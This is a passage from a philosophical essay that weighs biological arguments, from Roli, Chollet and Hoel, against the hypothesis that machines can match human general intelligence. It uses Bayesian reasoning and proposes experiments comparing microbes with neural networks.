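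A more serious problem is that the fourth step doesn't follow from the second. No one can list every English sentence in advance, because there are infinitely many, but a language model regularly writes sentences that nobody has written before. Finding a new use for an engine block doesn't require a complete list of its uses. No person has such a list or could find every use. Roli and colleagues would say that a language model only recombines what was implicit in its training data. But people also learn from experience that engine blocks are hard and coconuts break, and it is unclear why combining these facts counts as discovery in a person and not in a machine.

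A 2002 experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell is also hard to reconcile with their argument. They used an evolutionary algorithm to connect transistors on a circuit board to produce a steady electrical oscillation. One resulting circuit got its oscillation from nearby computers, using the tracks on the board as an aerial to pick up their signals and then amplifying them. Nothing in the program specified that the tracks could work as an aerial, or that there were signals to receive. Roli and colleagues could fairly reply that the researchers chose the goal, and they give a similar answer about deep learning, where designers decide what counts as success. But finding a new way to reach someone else's goal is still finding a new use for something, and it is most of what employers want from a machine.

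Roli and colleagues also concede that people may build powerful AI systems with "quite impressive and general abilities", and that it may be impossible to distinguish by experiment between real agency and a sophisticated imitation of an organism. They prefer their account because they think it explains more about living things. If the difference between agency and imitation might never appear in what a machine does, their argument gives little reason to doubt $H$, which is only about what machines can do.

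Roli and colleagues' argument that only organisms are general, because they can always find new uses for things, also conflicts with the claim that living things are specialised. Chollet held that every known intelligent system is highly specialised, and Goldfeder and colleagues say the same of people. The argument conflicts less directly with Hoel, since a rat could keep finding new uses for things and still die in the Arctic. But his further claim that an intelligence is an adaptation to a small portion of all possible problems fits badly with a mind whose opportunities have no fixed limit.

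A sceptic therefore can't simply add the two arguments together. Let $S$ be the claim that living intelligence is specialised. Anyone's belief in $H$ has to be an average of what they would believe if they learned that $S$ is true and what they would believe if they learned that it is false:

$$P(H) = P(H \mid S)\,P(S) + P(H \mid \text{not } S)\,P(\text{not } S)$$

Suppose someone gives $S$ and $H$ a probability of 50% each. If learning that $S$ is true would lower their belief in $H$ to 40%, then learning that $S$ is false has to raise it to 60%. If either result would make them more doubtful about machines, they should have been more doubtful already.

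### What would make the analogy strong

An analogy might count as evidence in one case from physics. Physicists can't experiment on black holes, so some of them study fluids that trap sound much as a black hole traps light. They model both systems with the same equations. Dardashti, Thébault and Winsberg argued in 2017 that observing the fluid's equivalent of Hawking radiation, the faint glow that theory predicts for black holes, would be evidence that black holes emit it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the objection that nobody knows whether these equations describe real black holes.

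The universal organism argument has no shared equations yet, but researchers could look for some. In the simple model of heat and cold, an exponent $a$ determined how well an organism did when it split its budget between two environments. Researchers could measure how quickly average performance falls in microbes and in neural networks as a fixed budget is spread over more environments or tasks. If very different systems followed the same curve, and data from microbes correctly predicted the results for networks not yet trained, biology would be good evidence about machines. The analogy would then pass Bartha's test, because the connection would demonstrably hold in the new case.

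Biologists would also need evidence that broad organisms are missing because they are impossible, not because evolution had no reason or no way to produce them. They could breed unrelated microbes with plenty of food in many environments at once, so that selection favoured breadth. If every lineage stopped improving at about the same level, even with more food, evolutionary history would be a much less likely explanation for the absence of broad organisms.

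Even this wouldn't count for much against $H$ unless the limit were close to human ability. Hoel argues in his second essay in The Intrinsic Perspective that real-world problems often have no solutions that are orders of magnitude more efficient than the ones people already use, because the world is chaotic, data are limited and some problems are inherently hard to compute. He is probably right about some problems, such as forecasting the weather a year ahead. If somebody showed that this was true of most of the mental work people do, it would be much stronger evidence against $H$ than the missing organism. If such a finding were certain when $H$ is false and only 5% likely when $H$ is true, it would lower a 50% belief in $H$ to about 5%.

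The most convincing evidence would come from the machines. If general models reached human level at most tasks, and every further improvement at one task made them worse at another no matter how much computation engineers added, that would confirm the limit Hoel inferred from animals.
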